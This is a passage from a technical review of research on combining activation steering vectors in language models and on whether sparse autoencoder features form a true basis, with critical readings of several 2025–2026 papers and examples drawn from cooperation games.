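This fits the idea that opposed vectors are harder to combine, but the behaviours conflict too. The expert vector comes from prompts that ask for advanced terminology and research citations, and the concise vector comes from prompts that ask for as few words as possible. Doing both well would be hard with any method, and the unsteered model already scored 7.5 for expertise. The experiment also seems small. All its trait scores are multiples of 1/16 after rounding, which suggests each averages about 16 answers.

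### Learning how to combine behaviours

Some researchers train vectors to combine behaviours instead of trying to fix the addition of contrastive vectors. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) learn vectors that they insert after the prompt as extra tokens. Keeping the model's own weights fixed, they train the vector for "answer in Spanish", for instance, until the model predicts the same next tokens as it does when given that instruction in words. They then train one more vector on many pairs of behaviours to act as an "and" between two behaviour vectors.

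The 15 behaviours are all easy to check automatically: five languages, four ranges of word counts, three styles of capitalisation and three numbers of sentences. Four of them were not used to train the "and" vector. The table shows how often Qwen3 8B met every requirement when a combination included at least one of those four.

| Method | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive vectors, added | 0.5% | 0.1% |
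| Behaviour tokens alone | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Behaviour tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 66.4% | 47.1% |
| Behaviour tokens joined by the learned "and" | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Written instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Learned "and" plus written instructions | 76.3% | 62.9% |

The learned "and" raised success with two behaviours by almost 15 points over the behaviour tokens alone. It also worked with three behaviours, although it was trained only on pairs. So the model can learn a general way to combine these behaviours, and part of the failure without the "and" comes from combining the tokens rather than from the individual tokens.

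The near-zero scores for contrastive vectors provide little evidence about whether the vectors compose. The answers averaged 1.1 for quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and Radevski and colleagues describe the outputs as broken. They also cite Stolfo and colleagues' finding that steering vectors used without instructions do far worse than instructions on this kind of requirement. A fair test of composition has to use vectors that each work on their own.

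The tokens' advantage over written instructions is also mostly specific to Qwen3 8B. In six other models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM, OLMo and Gemma families, the difference for two behaviours ranged from −2.5 to 2.6 points. In Qwen3 14B it was 3.0 points. Combining the tokens with instructions beat instructions alone in every model, though sometimes by only 0.3 points.

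Radevski and colleagues found that orthogonality mattered in training the "and" vector. They added a penalty that grows with the squared cosine between the "and" vector and each behaviour vector. In Qwen3 4B, when training started from the model's own vector for the word "and", the penalty raised success on unfamiliar pairs from 55.2% to 70.8%. When training started from zero, the method's default, the gain was only 2.2 points. In a separate test, success showed no trend as the penalty weight increased, going from 67.6% with no penalty to 65.0%, 69.1% and then 63.9%. The penalty doesn't affect the angles between the behaviour vectors, so even the large gain isn't evidence for Kang and colleagues' conjecture.

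### Vectors derived from fine-tuning

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that changes to a model's weights often combine better than steering vectors. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 3B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 E2B separately for each of three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points, and pompous, archaic language. Each run produced a LoRA adapter, a set of weight changes that researchers can scale up or down.

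If we increase the strength s of one adapter slightly from zero, the activation at a given layer starts to move in some direction. Kunda and colleagues average this movement over many prompts and use it as the steering vector for that adapter:

vₖ = average of ∂h/∂sₖ at s = 0

For small strengths, the activation with several adapters is then approximately

h(s) ≈ h + s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + s₃v₃

This is ordinary steering with a sum of vectors. It omits terms such as s₁s₂ ∂²h/∂s₁∂s₂, which measures how much one adapter changes another's effect on the activation. If this interaction is small, adding the vectors should closely reproduce the effect of adding the adapters. A refined version of the method trains a correction for each combination of adapters and is meant to keep such terms small.

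The researchers steered at one layer with every combination of the three styles and used a trained classifier to detect each style. The table shows the average share of answers in which the classifier found a style they were steering towards.

| Model | Contrastive vectors | Best existing method | First-order | First-order, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 24.5% | 25.4% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
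| Mistral 7B | 31.6% | 39.2% | 40.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 26.2% | 31.3% | 31.8% | 32.0% |

The improvement is large only in Qwen. In the other two models, the refined version beats the best existing method by 3.3 and 0.7 points. Each figure pools answers with one, two and three vectors, so a method that produced stronger vectors but combined them no better would still score higher. The separate results for one and two vectors would be more informative. The classifier was trained to detect a style, not to check whether the answer makes sense.

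Adding the adapters themselves worked much better than any of the vectors, averaging 78.2% across the three models. The simple first-order vectors from the same adapters reached 42.6%. These models can therefore express the styles together far more often than they do when steered. Part of the gap must come from the adapters changing every layer while the vectors change only one, so the approximation can't explain all of it.

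### When one vector brings out two behaviours

A vector can also have a side effect because the model has learned to associate two behaviours. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created such associations in Qwen3.5 9B and gpt-oss-20B. They trained the models on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about an invented character with two unrelated behaviours. One character, for example, loves owls and acacia trees.

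After this training, neither behaviour appeared in the models' answers. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models to name the owl as their favourite animal, they also began to prefer acacias. Across three characters and both models, the second behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. Without the documents, the same fine-tuning never produced the second behaviour. Even with the documents, fine-tuning Qwen on a similar behaviour, such as a love of cats, rarely produced it.

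The effect doesn't require fine-tuning. System prompts that asked only for the first behaviour also brought out the second in 45% to 56% of answers on average, depending on the character. A model that hadn't seen the documents showed the second behaviour in none of its answers. Hahm and colleagues report that activation steering can also bring it out.

An owl vector could make a model love acacias in two ways. The vector might contain part of the direction for loving acacias, or it might contain only the owl direction, with later layers producing the acacia preference because the model has learned that the two go together. A researcher could test which is happening by removing the owl vector's component along the acacia vector, much as Ferraz and colleagues removed the part of their vector that favoured one answer letter.

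If steering with the remaining vector still produces the acacia preference, the overlap can't be the whole explanation. Later layers may link a love of owls to a love of acacias, or the model may also represent a love of acacias along other directions. If the preference disappears but the vector still makes the model love owls as much as before, the overlap was probably responsible. The experiment also needs a control that removes an equally large component along a random direction, since any such change could weaken the vector.

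The effects of the altruism and expectation vectors may also overlap. If a model was trained on many stories in which generous people also trust others, the altruism vector might on its own make the model more optimistic about its partner. The effect of steering with both vectors could then be smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

Hahm and colleagues also say that couplings "compose", but they mean that associations form a chain, not that two vectors are used together. One set of documents linked behaviours A and B, and another linked B and C. Fine-tuning Qwen on A then brought out C in 64% to 100% of answers, although no document mentioned A and C together. An altruism vector could therefore have side effects that are hard to trace to the training text.

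### From writing style to cooperation

None of these experiments combined two vectors for cooperative traits, and none measured choices in a game. The closest was Ghasemi and colleagues' test of empathy with sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini scored empathy from signs such as compassionate language and validation of feelings, so a model could get the top score and still keep all the money in a Dictator game. Sun and Zhang's results for their forgiveness vector already showed how much a judge's rating can differ from a model's choices.

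The coherence results from the writing-style experiments probably carry over best to the altruism and expectation vectors. Those experiments used the same model and method as Sun and Zhang's altruism vector, and in some cases the same layer. Combining two vectors near full strength usually made the text incoherent, so adding the altruism and expectation vectors together will probably require a lower strength for each than using it alone.

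The drops in style scores are a poorer guide to how cooperation vectors combine, because two writing styles have to share the same text. A bulleted list, for example, leaves little room for long, flowing sentences. Altruism and optimism about a partner don't compete like this, because a single decision to cooperate can express both. A decision also takes only a few tokens, so the steered model has fewer tokens in which to become incoherent than when it writes an email.

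Another complication, described earlier, is that altruism and expectations affect the same choice in a game, so the payoffs alone can make the two vectors interact. Results on writing styles, each with its own score, don't show whether the two vectors would reinforce or weaken each other, or by how much.

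## Whether sparse autoencoder features form a basis

A feature basis is the set of directions in which a model represents and uses concepts, and SAE features are an obvious candidate. To qualify, an SAE's dictionary would have to be complete, covering everything the model represents, and atomic, meaning that none of its features breaks down into simpler ones. Training another SAE on the same model should produce the same features. Changing any feature should also alter the model's behaviour in a way that fits the feature's meaning.

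*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) defines canonical units as complete, atomic and unique. Steering also depends on the units' causal role, which this definition leaves out. All four requirements affect how two features combine. For example, if a "forgiveness" feature is partly a "cooperation" feature, adding both does not add one unit of each concept.

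### More directions than dimensions

In linear algebra, a basis lets you write any vector as a weighted sum of its members in exactly one way. A basis for a 4,096-dimensional space has exactly 4,096 members, so a dictionary with 65,536 features can't be a basis.

In a plane with three feature directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), the activation (1, 1) can be written exactly as the sum of the first two directions at level 1 or as the diagonal alone at level 1.41. The sparsity penalty adds up the levels, which gives 2 for the pair and 1.41 for the diagonal, so training favours the diagonal. TopK also favours it, because the diagonal uses one active feature instead of two. Neither rule depends on which description matches the model's own computation.

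Sparsity removes much of the ambiguity in higher dimensions. If an activation had two exact descriptions with at most 50 active features each, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 100 directions that adds up to zero, and 100 unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions almost never cancel like that. But the argument fails if the dictionary contains a feature that is a sum of others, like the diagonal. SAEs also reconstruct activations only approximately, so several sets of features may fit about equally well. Even when a description is unique within one dictionary, another dictionary can give a different one.

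### What smaller dictionaries miss

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If adding a feature lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the smaller SAE lacked that information. If the error rises, the feature duplicates something the smaller SAE already had, so the researchers swapped it in for its counterparts there. They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two from Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B.

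In GPT-2, adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one tended to reduce the smaller SAE's error if the feature's cosine with every feature already there was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of them activates on "make sure", and its cosine with its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE was about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on text that activates this feature than on other text, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher.

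This is good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but the count of 657 may overstate how many concepts are missing. A feature that combines three perpendicular features equally has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it would count as new even though it is only a mix of those three. The drop in error from adding a feature is stronger evidence than the cosine.

The error also kept falling as the dictionary grew, from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304, while the average number of active features rose only from 35 to 44. Concepts missing from the smaller dictionaries explain only part of this drop. When Leask and colleagues replaced groups of similar features in a smaller SAE with their counterparts from a larger one, the error usually fell too. A larger dictionary therefore reduces the error partly by describing the same information more efficiently.

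### Features built from other features

Leask and colleagues illustrate the efficiency gain with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The nine features give a sparser description, but they hide that colour and shape vary independently.

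The researchers looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of the first. The first SAE, trained on GPT-2, had 49,152 decoder directions, and the meta-SAE rebuilt each one from an average of about four of its own 2,304 features. The direction for "Einstein" broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

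The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, whereas the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and replacing them with the closest ordinary features made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

Large SAEs clearly contain many features that overlap with simpler ones in an orderly way. It's less clear that the "Einstein" feature is only a sum of simpler features. The 45% of the variance that they leave unexplained could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Later layers might also respond to the whole direction as a unit, and testing that would require an experiment on the model's behaviour.

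A feature with a clear label may not be atomic. Chojnacki describes the good-faith feature in Llama 3 8B as having a single meaning, but it activates in both religious and business texts. Its direction might combine honesty, negotiation and faith, and any of these could explain its effect on the game.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. When they trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found the same inconsistency in three models and several types of SAE. TopK SAEs were less consistent across seeds than those trained with the standard sparsity penalty, even at the same level of sparsity.

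*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the missing 70% matter less than one would expect from their number. It estimates how likely each feature is to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

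Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features can come from the same small subspace in every run, even though the individual directions differ. Suppose a concept fills a plane, and one SAE learns directions at 0°, 120° and 240°. Non-negative combinations of these directions can rebuild any vector in the plane. Another seed might produce directions at 60°, 180° and 300°, which can do the same. The closest pair across the two SAEs has a cosine of only 0.5, so a feature-by-feature comparison would find no match, although both SAEs capture the same information.

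Differences between training seeds matter less for a vector that sums many features than for a single feature. The altruism vector for Llama 3.1 8B, described earlier, comes from TopK autoencoders, the less consistent type. Another seed might yield a different list of 2,048 features but nearly the same sum, since both sums approximate the difference between the generous and selfish prompts. A single "good faith" feature is more sensitive to the seed. Finding a similar feature under a second seed, with a similar effect on the game, would strengthen the case for treating it as a unit.

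### Evidence that a feature has a causal role

The usual interpretability scores are weak evidence that a model uses a feature, because they measure how well a description in words predicts when the feature is active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations.

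Shi and colleagues rank claims about features from the weakest, that a feature is present in an activation, to the strongest, that it explains the network's computation. To support the stronger claims, researchers must change the feature and measure the effect on behaviour. Arad and colleagues used output scores to show that many features do poorly on such tests when steered alone.

### Splitting and absorption

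As a dictionary grows, one broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. A feature for mathematics might split into features for algebra and geometry. In one small language model, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into features for letters, digits and encoded text.

Splitting leaves a researcher who wants the broad concept with several incomplete directions. Absorption is harder to notice because the broad feature still exists but stays inactive in some cases where the concept is present. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for words that start with S. If the SAE also has a feature for the word "short", that feature can represent the initial S as well, and the general feature then stays inactive on "short".

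Training for sparsity encourages absorption. Suppose a parent concept and a child concept lie along perpendicular directions, and the child never appears without the parent. When both are present at level 1, the standard penalty is 2 if they have separate features, but 1.41 if one feature represents the combination, as in the plane above. Jin and colleagues prove that both the standard penalty and TopK favour absorption.

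The proof assumes that the combined feature can rebuild every activation exactly, which requires the parent and child to appear in constant proportions. If the parent is at level 3 and the child at level 1, a combined feature that weights them equally can't rebuild the activation alone, so a TopK autoencoder needs two active features with or without absorption. Absorption should therefore be most common among concepts that nearly always appear together at similar strengths, such as a word and its first letter.

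Co-activation is not enough to identify absorbed pairs of features in a dictionary. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-2 SAE feature for times such as "today" and "morning". Co-activation alone made a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" look like one of its children, because the time feature was weakly active on the same tokens. *Tree SAE* therefore also trains a classifier to find the child concept's direction, and checks that the decoder directions of both features align with it.

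### Adding a parent and its child

Absorption can make two features combine badly even if the model itself represents the concepts separately. Let w₁ be the model's direction for concept 1 and w₂ its direction for concept 2, which occurs only together with concept 1. An SAE with full absorption learns w₁ for texts with concept 1 alone, and w₁ + w₂ for texts with both. If a researcher reads the two labels and adds both features at a strength of 1, the activation moves by

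w₁ + (w₁ + w₂) = 2w₁ + w₂

The intended change was w₁ + w₂, so the push towards the parent concept is twice as large as it should be. Decoder directions normally have length 1, so the second feature is (w₁ + w₂)/√2. Adding both features at strength α then pushes by 1.71α along w₁ and 0.71α along w₂, a slightly worse imbalance of 2.4 to 1.

For example, cooperation could be the parent and forgiveness after betrayal the child. Forgiving a betrayal here means cooperating again, so the child never appears without the parent. The "cooperation" feature might then be active on ordinary cooperation but not on cooperation that follows a betrayal. This pair is hypothetical.

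Steering with both features would push the model towards cooperation twice and towards forgiveness once. The model might cooperate with everybody, including players who had never betrayed it, and a researcher could mistake this for synergy between the two concepts. Subtracting the "forgiveness" feature to make the model less forgiving would also make it less cooperative in general. To steer towards forgiveness alone, the researcher would have to subtract w₁ from w₁ + w₂.

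If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between w₁ and the combined direction is 0.71. A cosine that high between two features is therefore a reason to suspect absorption before adding them, although the model may instead represent two related concepts along overlapping directions.

### Training methods that reduce absorption

Several new types of SAE aim to prevent splitting and absorption. A Matryoshka SAE has nested dictionaries, each trained to reconstruct the activation using only its own features. A small inner dictionary is too small to include a feature for the word "short", so its feature for words starting with S has to activate on it. OrtSAE penalises decoder directions that overlap.

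Jin and colleagues add a penalty to ordinary training that is computed over a batch of tokens. For each feature and its nearest neighbour in the dictionary, they take the square root of the sum of squared activation levels over the batch, then add the two results. Suppose a parent concept appears at level 1 in ten tokens, and its child appears at level 1 in one of them. The standard penalty is 11 with separate features and 10.4 with absorption, so absorption is penalised less. The batch penalty is √10 + 1 = 4.16 with separate features and √9 + √2 = 4.41 with absorption, so separate features are penalised less. The batch penalty also grows with the squared cosine between the two features' directions, so it has little effect on unrelated features.

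They compared the methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 65,536 features, about 100 of them active at a time. The table shows averages over five seeds. The overlap column gives the average of each feature's highest cosine similarity with any other feature. The next column gives the number of features needed to detect a word's first letter. The last column measures how well the SAE preserves the model's output, where 1 is perfect.

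| SAE | Absorption rate | Overlap | Features per letter | Output preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 1.10 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 1.07 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 1.06 | 0.962 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 1.04 | 0.963 |

C2R reduces absorption by about two thirds, and Matryoshka by about four fifths. The paper's text says C2R has the lowest absorption in this comparison, but in its own figures Matryoshka's rate is little more than half of C2R's. Elsewhere, Jin and colleagues set Matryoshka aside because it reconstructs activations less accurately, although the difference in the last column is small. Some of the improvement in overlap is expected, because OrtSAE and C2R both penalise overlapping directions during training.

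The tests for splitting and absorption use the first letters of words, where the right answer is known. They can't show whether a cooperation feature has exceptions. Splitting was already rare by this measure before anyone tried to fix it, at 1.10 features per letter.

Better-separated features don't always give better control. C2R did about as well as BatchTopK in a test that changes one attribute of a place, such as a city's country, while leaving others alone. It did better than BatchTopK on two other intervention tests, where it roughly matched Matryoshka. Jin and colleagues also warn that their penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions overlap somewhat. If a model represents altruism and trust along overlapping directions, forcing them apart would make the SAE's features less faithful to the model.

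Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. It assigns each child feature to a parent and lets the child activate only when the parent does, so a parent can't be inactive while one of its assigned children is active. On GPT-2 Small, it was close to Matryoshka on splitting and absorption and reconstructed activations more accurately. But many of its features never activated, and some of its parent-child pairs were still unrelated.

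### Concepts that need several dimensions

Even a perfectly trained SAE would have trouble with concepts that don't fit on one direction. Modell gives a definition of superposition that allows for them:

activation = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + φₘ(zₘ) + the rest

Each z is the value of one concept, which may be a year, a place on a map, or a yes or no. Each φ is a function that turns this value into a vector, which may span several dimensions. If every φ(z) is z times a fixed direction, the equation reduces to the earlier sum of concept directions. Under the broader definition, the vectors for different concepts are still summed, but adding two values of the same concept need not add their vectors.

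Suppose a model stores release years on a half circle, with 1950 at (1, 0), 1985 at (0, 1) and 2020 at (−1, 0). The contrastive vector from 1950 to 2020 is (−2, 0). Adding half of it to the 1950 activation gives (0, 0), which represents no year, instead of (0, 1), the point for 1985, which is halfway between the two years. Adding the vector for 1985 to the 1950 activation gives (1, 1), which points towards about 1967.

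Modell therefore steered Llama 2 7B with a different vector for each target year, each taken from a curve fitted in three dimensions. Steering worked best at layer 8 or 14 of the 32, depending on the decade of the work, and did almost nothing from layer 20 on. Success also varied with the target year. Modell could roughly separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s along the fitted curve. An SAE might cover such a curve with one feature per decade, and a larger SAE might use one for every few years. This would look like feature splitting, but no single set of separate directions is the right one, and an SAE trained with another seed could divide the curve at different points.

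A model's willingness to cooperate could have a similar shape if it depends on the partner's record and the stakes together. The cooperation studies all steer along a fixed direction or a fixed sum of directions, so they wouldn't reveal this. One sign would be a vector that works well after some histories and fails after others, whatever its strength.

### Steering with several features at once

Chojnacki warns that adding two features at the same layer may not produce the sum of their concepts, because the dictionary has more features than the activation has dimensions. He suggests steering at several layers instead, but tests neither approach. The shortage of dimensions is probably not the main problem, because two unrelated directions in Gemma 2B's 2,048-dimensional activations are nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of only about 0.02.

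Related features are more likely to cause problems when combined, and adding them at separate layers wouldn't necessarily help. If a researcher adds a cooperation feature at one layer and a forgiveness feature that contains cooperation at a later one, the residual stream carries the first addition forward, so the model is still pushed toward cooperation twice unless the layers in between remove part of that addition.

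Most experiments with several features combine them into a single vector for one behaviour. In 2025, Soo and colleagues introduced feature-guided activation additions, which build such a vector from contrasting examples. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses a simplified version as a baseline. This baseline subtracts average feature levels, as sparse activation steering does, but keeps only a chosen number of the largest positive and negative differences. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) builds its vectors for steering a model's language in much the same way. *SAIF* (2025) instead compares the same input with and without an instruction, and ranks features by how often the instruction switches them on.

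Weighting features by their average levels has an advantage over choosing them by label, because it avoids the double push. Suppose half of the cooperative texts show ordinary cooperation and half show forgiveness after a betrayal, while the opposing texts show neither. With full absorption, each of the two features has an average level of 0.5, and their weighted sum is

0.5w₁ + 0.5(w₁ + w₂) = w₁ + 0.5w₂

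This is the true average difference between the two sets of texts, since all the cooperative texts contain cooperation and half contain forgiveness. The weights are right because they come from texts on which the SAE had already split the representation between the two features. The advantage shrinks if the researcher drops either feature. Absorption makes this more likely because it halves how often the cooperation feature is active, which lowers its rank.

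Some evidence suggests that the features researchers select don't overlap much. *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the directions of its top features are approximately perpendicular to one another. But a few absorbed pairs could matter a great deal in a small set of features.

These methods each steer a single behaviour, so they don't show what happens when a researcher adds features for two concepts. Testing this would take the four conditions described earlier. Repeating the experiment with an SAE trained from another seed would help separate the model's own behaviour from how one dictionary happened to divide the concepts.

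## What a failure to compose would show

Suppose a researcher steers a model with two cooperation vectors, runs all four conditions, and finds that the joint effect isn't the sum of the separate ones. It's tempting to conclude that the model doesn't use these two directions as its units. The argument for that conclusion has three premises:

1. Each direction is one of the model's units, so the model's state for both concepts contains the sum of the two directions.
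2. Adding both steering vectors puts the model in that state.
3. Later layers use each unit independently enough for the effects to add.

If all three premises are true, the effects add. So if they don't add, at least one premise is false, but the failure alone doesn't show which.

A failure is stronger evidence against the claim that the directions are units when the researcher has checked the other two premises well, so most of the work is checking them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that the directions are units, and directions that aren't units have additive effects 10% of the time. Suppose also that units have additive effects only when both of the other premises hold. If each premise has a 40% chance of holding, units have additive effects 16% of the time, and a failure lowers the probability that the directions are units from 50% to 48%. If separate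 tests have raised each premise's chance to 90%, units have additive effects 81% of the time, and a failure lowers the probability from 50% to 17%.

### Whether the model's own states add

The claim about units fails if a concept needs more than one direction, as release years do in Llama 2 7B. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives an example of steering with days of the week, which lie on a curve in a model's activations. Moving an activation in a straight line from one day to another made the model's predictions jump between non-adjacent days. Moving it along the curve from Monday to Thursday made the predictions pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

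A contrastive vector is the difference between two average activations, so it captures a single direction. If the model represents altruism along a curve, a failure to compose might correctly show that the altruism vector isn't one of the units the model combines. But the model could still combine altruism with optimism by adding a point on one curve to a point on another. The failure would then be evidence against each concept having a single direction, but not against the model combining concepts by addition.

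The claim also fails if a combination of concepts has a direction of its own. The 12 joint personality directions that Zai and colleagues extracted from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B seem to be examples, since sums of single-trait directions left a substantial part of them unexplained. But some of the remainder is probably noise, because each direction comes from only ten high-scoring and ten low-scoring characters, who answered five questions each. If every estimated direction had a cosine of 0.9 with the true one and the errors were independent, the cosine between the estimated joint direction and the estimated sum would be about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even if the true directions added perfectly. That would leave about a third of the joint direction's squared length unexplained. Extracting the joint direction again from different characters would show how much of the remainder is noise.

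A grid of combinations gives a stronger test than a single pair. If each vector is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, such as red plus square for "red square", then the vectors for all combinations of N colours and N shapes vary in at most 2N − 2 dimensions. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact and reports that colour and shape separate cleanly in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

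The same design would work for cooperation. A researcher could write prompts that combine each of four levels of altruism with each of four levels of optimism, and average the activations for each of the 16 combinations. If each trait has one direction and the two directions add, the 16 averages lie in a plane, apart from noise. If the traits need several directions but still add, the averages can vary in up to six dimensions. If the traits don't add, the averages can vary in up to 15 dimensions.

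### Whether the vectors reach that state

A steering vector may contain more than its intended concept. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) treats the difference between two activations as a weighted sum of several concept directions, and notes that vectors estimated from samples usually differ from the ideal vector. Suppose the altruism vector is a + 0.5p and the expectation vector is e + 0.5p, where a, e and p are the directions for altruism, expectation and politeness. Their sum is a + e + p, which has twice as much politeness as either vector alone.

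When two vectors overlap, for example because both add politeness, they interact only if the model's response is not proportional to the total amount added. A little politeness might change nothing, while twice as much makes the model apologise instead of choosing a move.

Steering may also produce activations unlike any the model normally has. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector almost surely gives an activation that no prompt could produce, and argues that this extends to trained models. Such an activation can still be very close to an ordinary one. Prompts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, so the activations they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and almost any change, however small, will miss them all. The result also covers single vectors that steer well. The important questions for composition are how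 far the steered activation lies from ordinary ones and whether adding the second vector takes it much further.

The most direct check is to compare the summed vectors with what prompts do. Let s₁, s₂ and s₁₂ be the activation shifts caused by prompts for altruism, for optimism about others, and for both. The researcher compares these with the summed steering vectors, v₁ + v₂, and then steers with each sum:

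- If s₁₂ is close to s₁ + s₂ but v₁ + v₂ points elsewhere, the steering vectors are at fault.
- If v₁ + v₂ is close to s₁₂ and the effects still don't add, the cause lies in the later layers or in the game.
- If s₁₂ differs from s₁ + s₂ by more than noise, and steering with s₁₂ reproduces the behaviour of the prompted model while steering with s₁ + s₂ doesn't, the two directions aren't the units.

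A weakness of the comparison is that a prompt stays in the model's context, where later layers can attend to it again, while a steering vector is added at only one layer. Steering with s₁₂ could therefore fall short of the prompt even if s₁₂ is exactly right.

### Whether later layers use the directions separately

True units can fail to compose. Shi and colleagues describe a toy network that stores three features in a plane, with directions 120° apart. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and sets any negative result to zero. If one feature is active at level 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If two features are active at level 1, the reading for each of them is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If all three are active at level 1, the directions cancel and all three readings are 0.

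These directions are the network's units by construction, and its activations are exact sums of them. Yet two features together have half the sum of their separate effects. Toy networks learn such arrangements when features rarely occur together, because the errors are then rare. Two traits that rarely appear in the same text might fail to compose in a language model for the same reason.

Normalisation, the rescaling of activations before each layer, has a similar but more general effect. Suppose the activation has length 10, normalisation rescales it to length 10, and we add two steering vectors at right angles to the activation and to each other. If both vectors have length 3, the layer's input has a component of 2.87 along the first vector when we add it alone and 2.76 when we add both, a loss of 4%. If both have length 10, the component falls from 7.07 to 5.77, a loss of 18%. Any second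 vector with the same length and angles would cause the same loss, whatever concept it represents.

Attention, the step in which a model decides how much each token should draw on earlier ones, can multiply two vectors together. It scores a pair of tokens by combining their activations hᵢ and hⱼ through a learned matrix M. If the researcher steers both tokens, the score is

(hᵢ + v₁ + v₂) · M(hⱼ + v₁ + v₂)

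which contains the terms v₁ · Mv₂ and v₂ · Mv₁. Neither appears when only one vector is on. If the researcher steers only the generated tokens, these terms change how much attention those tokens get compared with the prompt, which is where the model finds the payoffs.

Later layers may also have learned that two concepts go together. Hahm and colleagues tested this by steering Qwen3.5 9B after training it on documents about three invented characters. A vector for a character's first behaviour also produced the second, in up to 60%, 90% and 70% of answers for the three characters. After they removed the vector's component along the second behaviour's own vector, the second behaviour still appeared in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of answers. When the model had not been trained on the documents, steering never produced the second behaviour.

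These are the highest rates from a search over layers and strengths, and they are all multiples of 10%, which suggests that each setting was tested with ten answers. The small changes after the removal therefore mean little. But the second behaviour persisted, which is good evidence that the overlap between the two vectors wasn't the main cause. If a model has linked altruism with optimism in this way, steering with both vectors may have less effect than the sum of their separate effects, even though the model has a separate direction for each trait.

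A late layer can also counteract the steering, as the final layer of Llama 3 8B seemed to do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A ceiling on the score or the game's payoffs can produce an interaction even when every layer processes the two directions separately.

### A sum is the same in every basis

Even a failure that ruled out the two directions as units wouldn't show which other directions are the units. Take two vectors in a plane, (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose sum is (1, 1). If we turn the axes by 45°, the same vectors become (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), and their sum becomes (1.41, 0). The numbers have changed, but the sum is the same arrow, and the model receives the same activation. For any matrix R that converts one set of coordinates into another,

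R(v₁ + v₂) = Rv₁ + Rv₂

Adding two contrastive vectors gives the same sum, and the same model behaviour, whether a researcher describes the vectors by their effect on individual neurons, by SAE features or in any other basis. As Shi and colleagues point out, rotating the coordinates changes which features a neuron responds to but not the overlaps between feature directions. A failed addition therefore can't be evidence for one basis over another. Methods that set negative feature levels to zero, such as sparse activation steering, are an exception because they do more than add vectors, and their results can depend on the dictionary.

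Evidence for a basis has to come from comparing different pairs of directions. For example, the effect of steering on some behaviour might be x² + y, where x and y are the distances moved along two perpendicular directions. Moving by 1 along either direction has an effect of 1, and moving along both has an effect of 2, so the effects add. Steering along the two diagonals of the same plane, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), has separate effects of 1.21 and −0.21. These add up to 1, but steering along both diagonals has an effect of 2, because it moves the activation to (1.41, 0).

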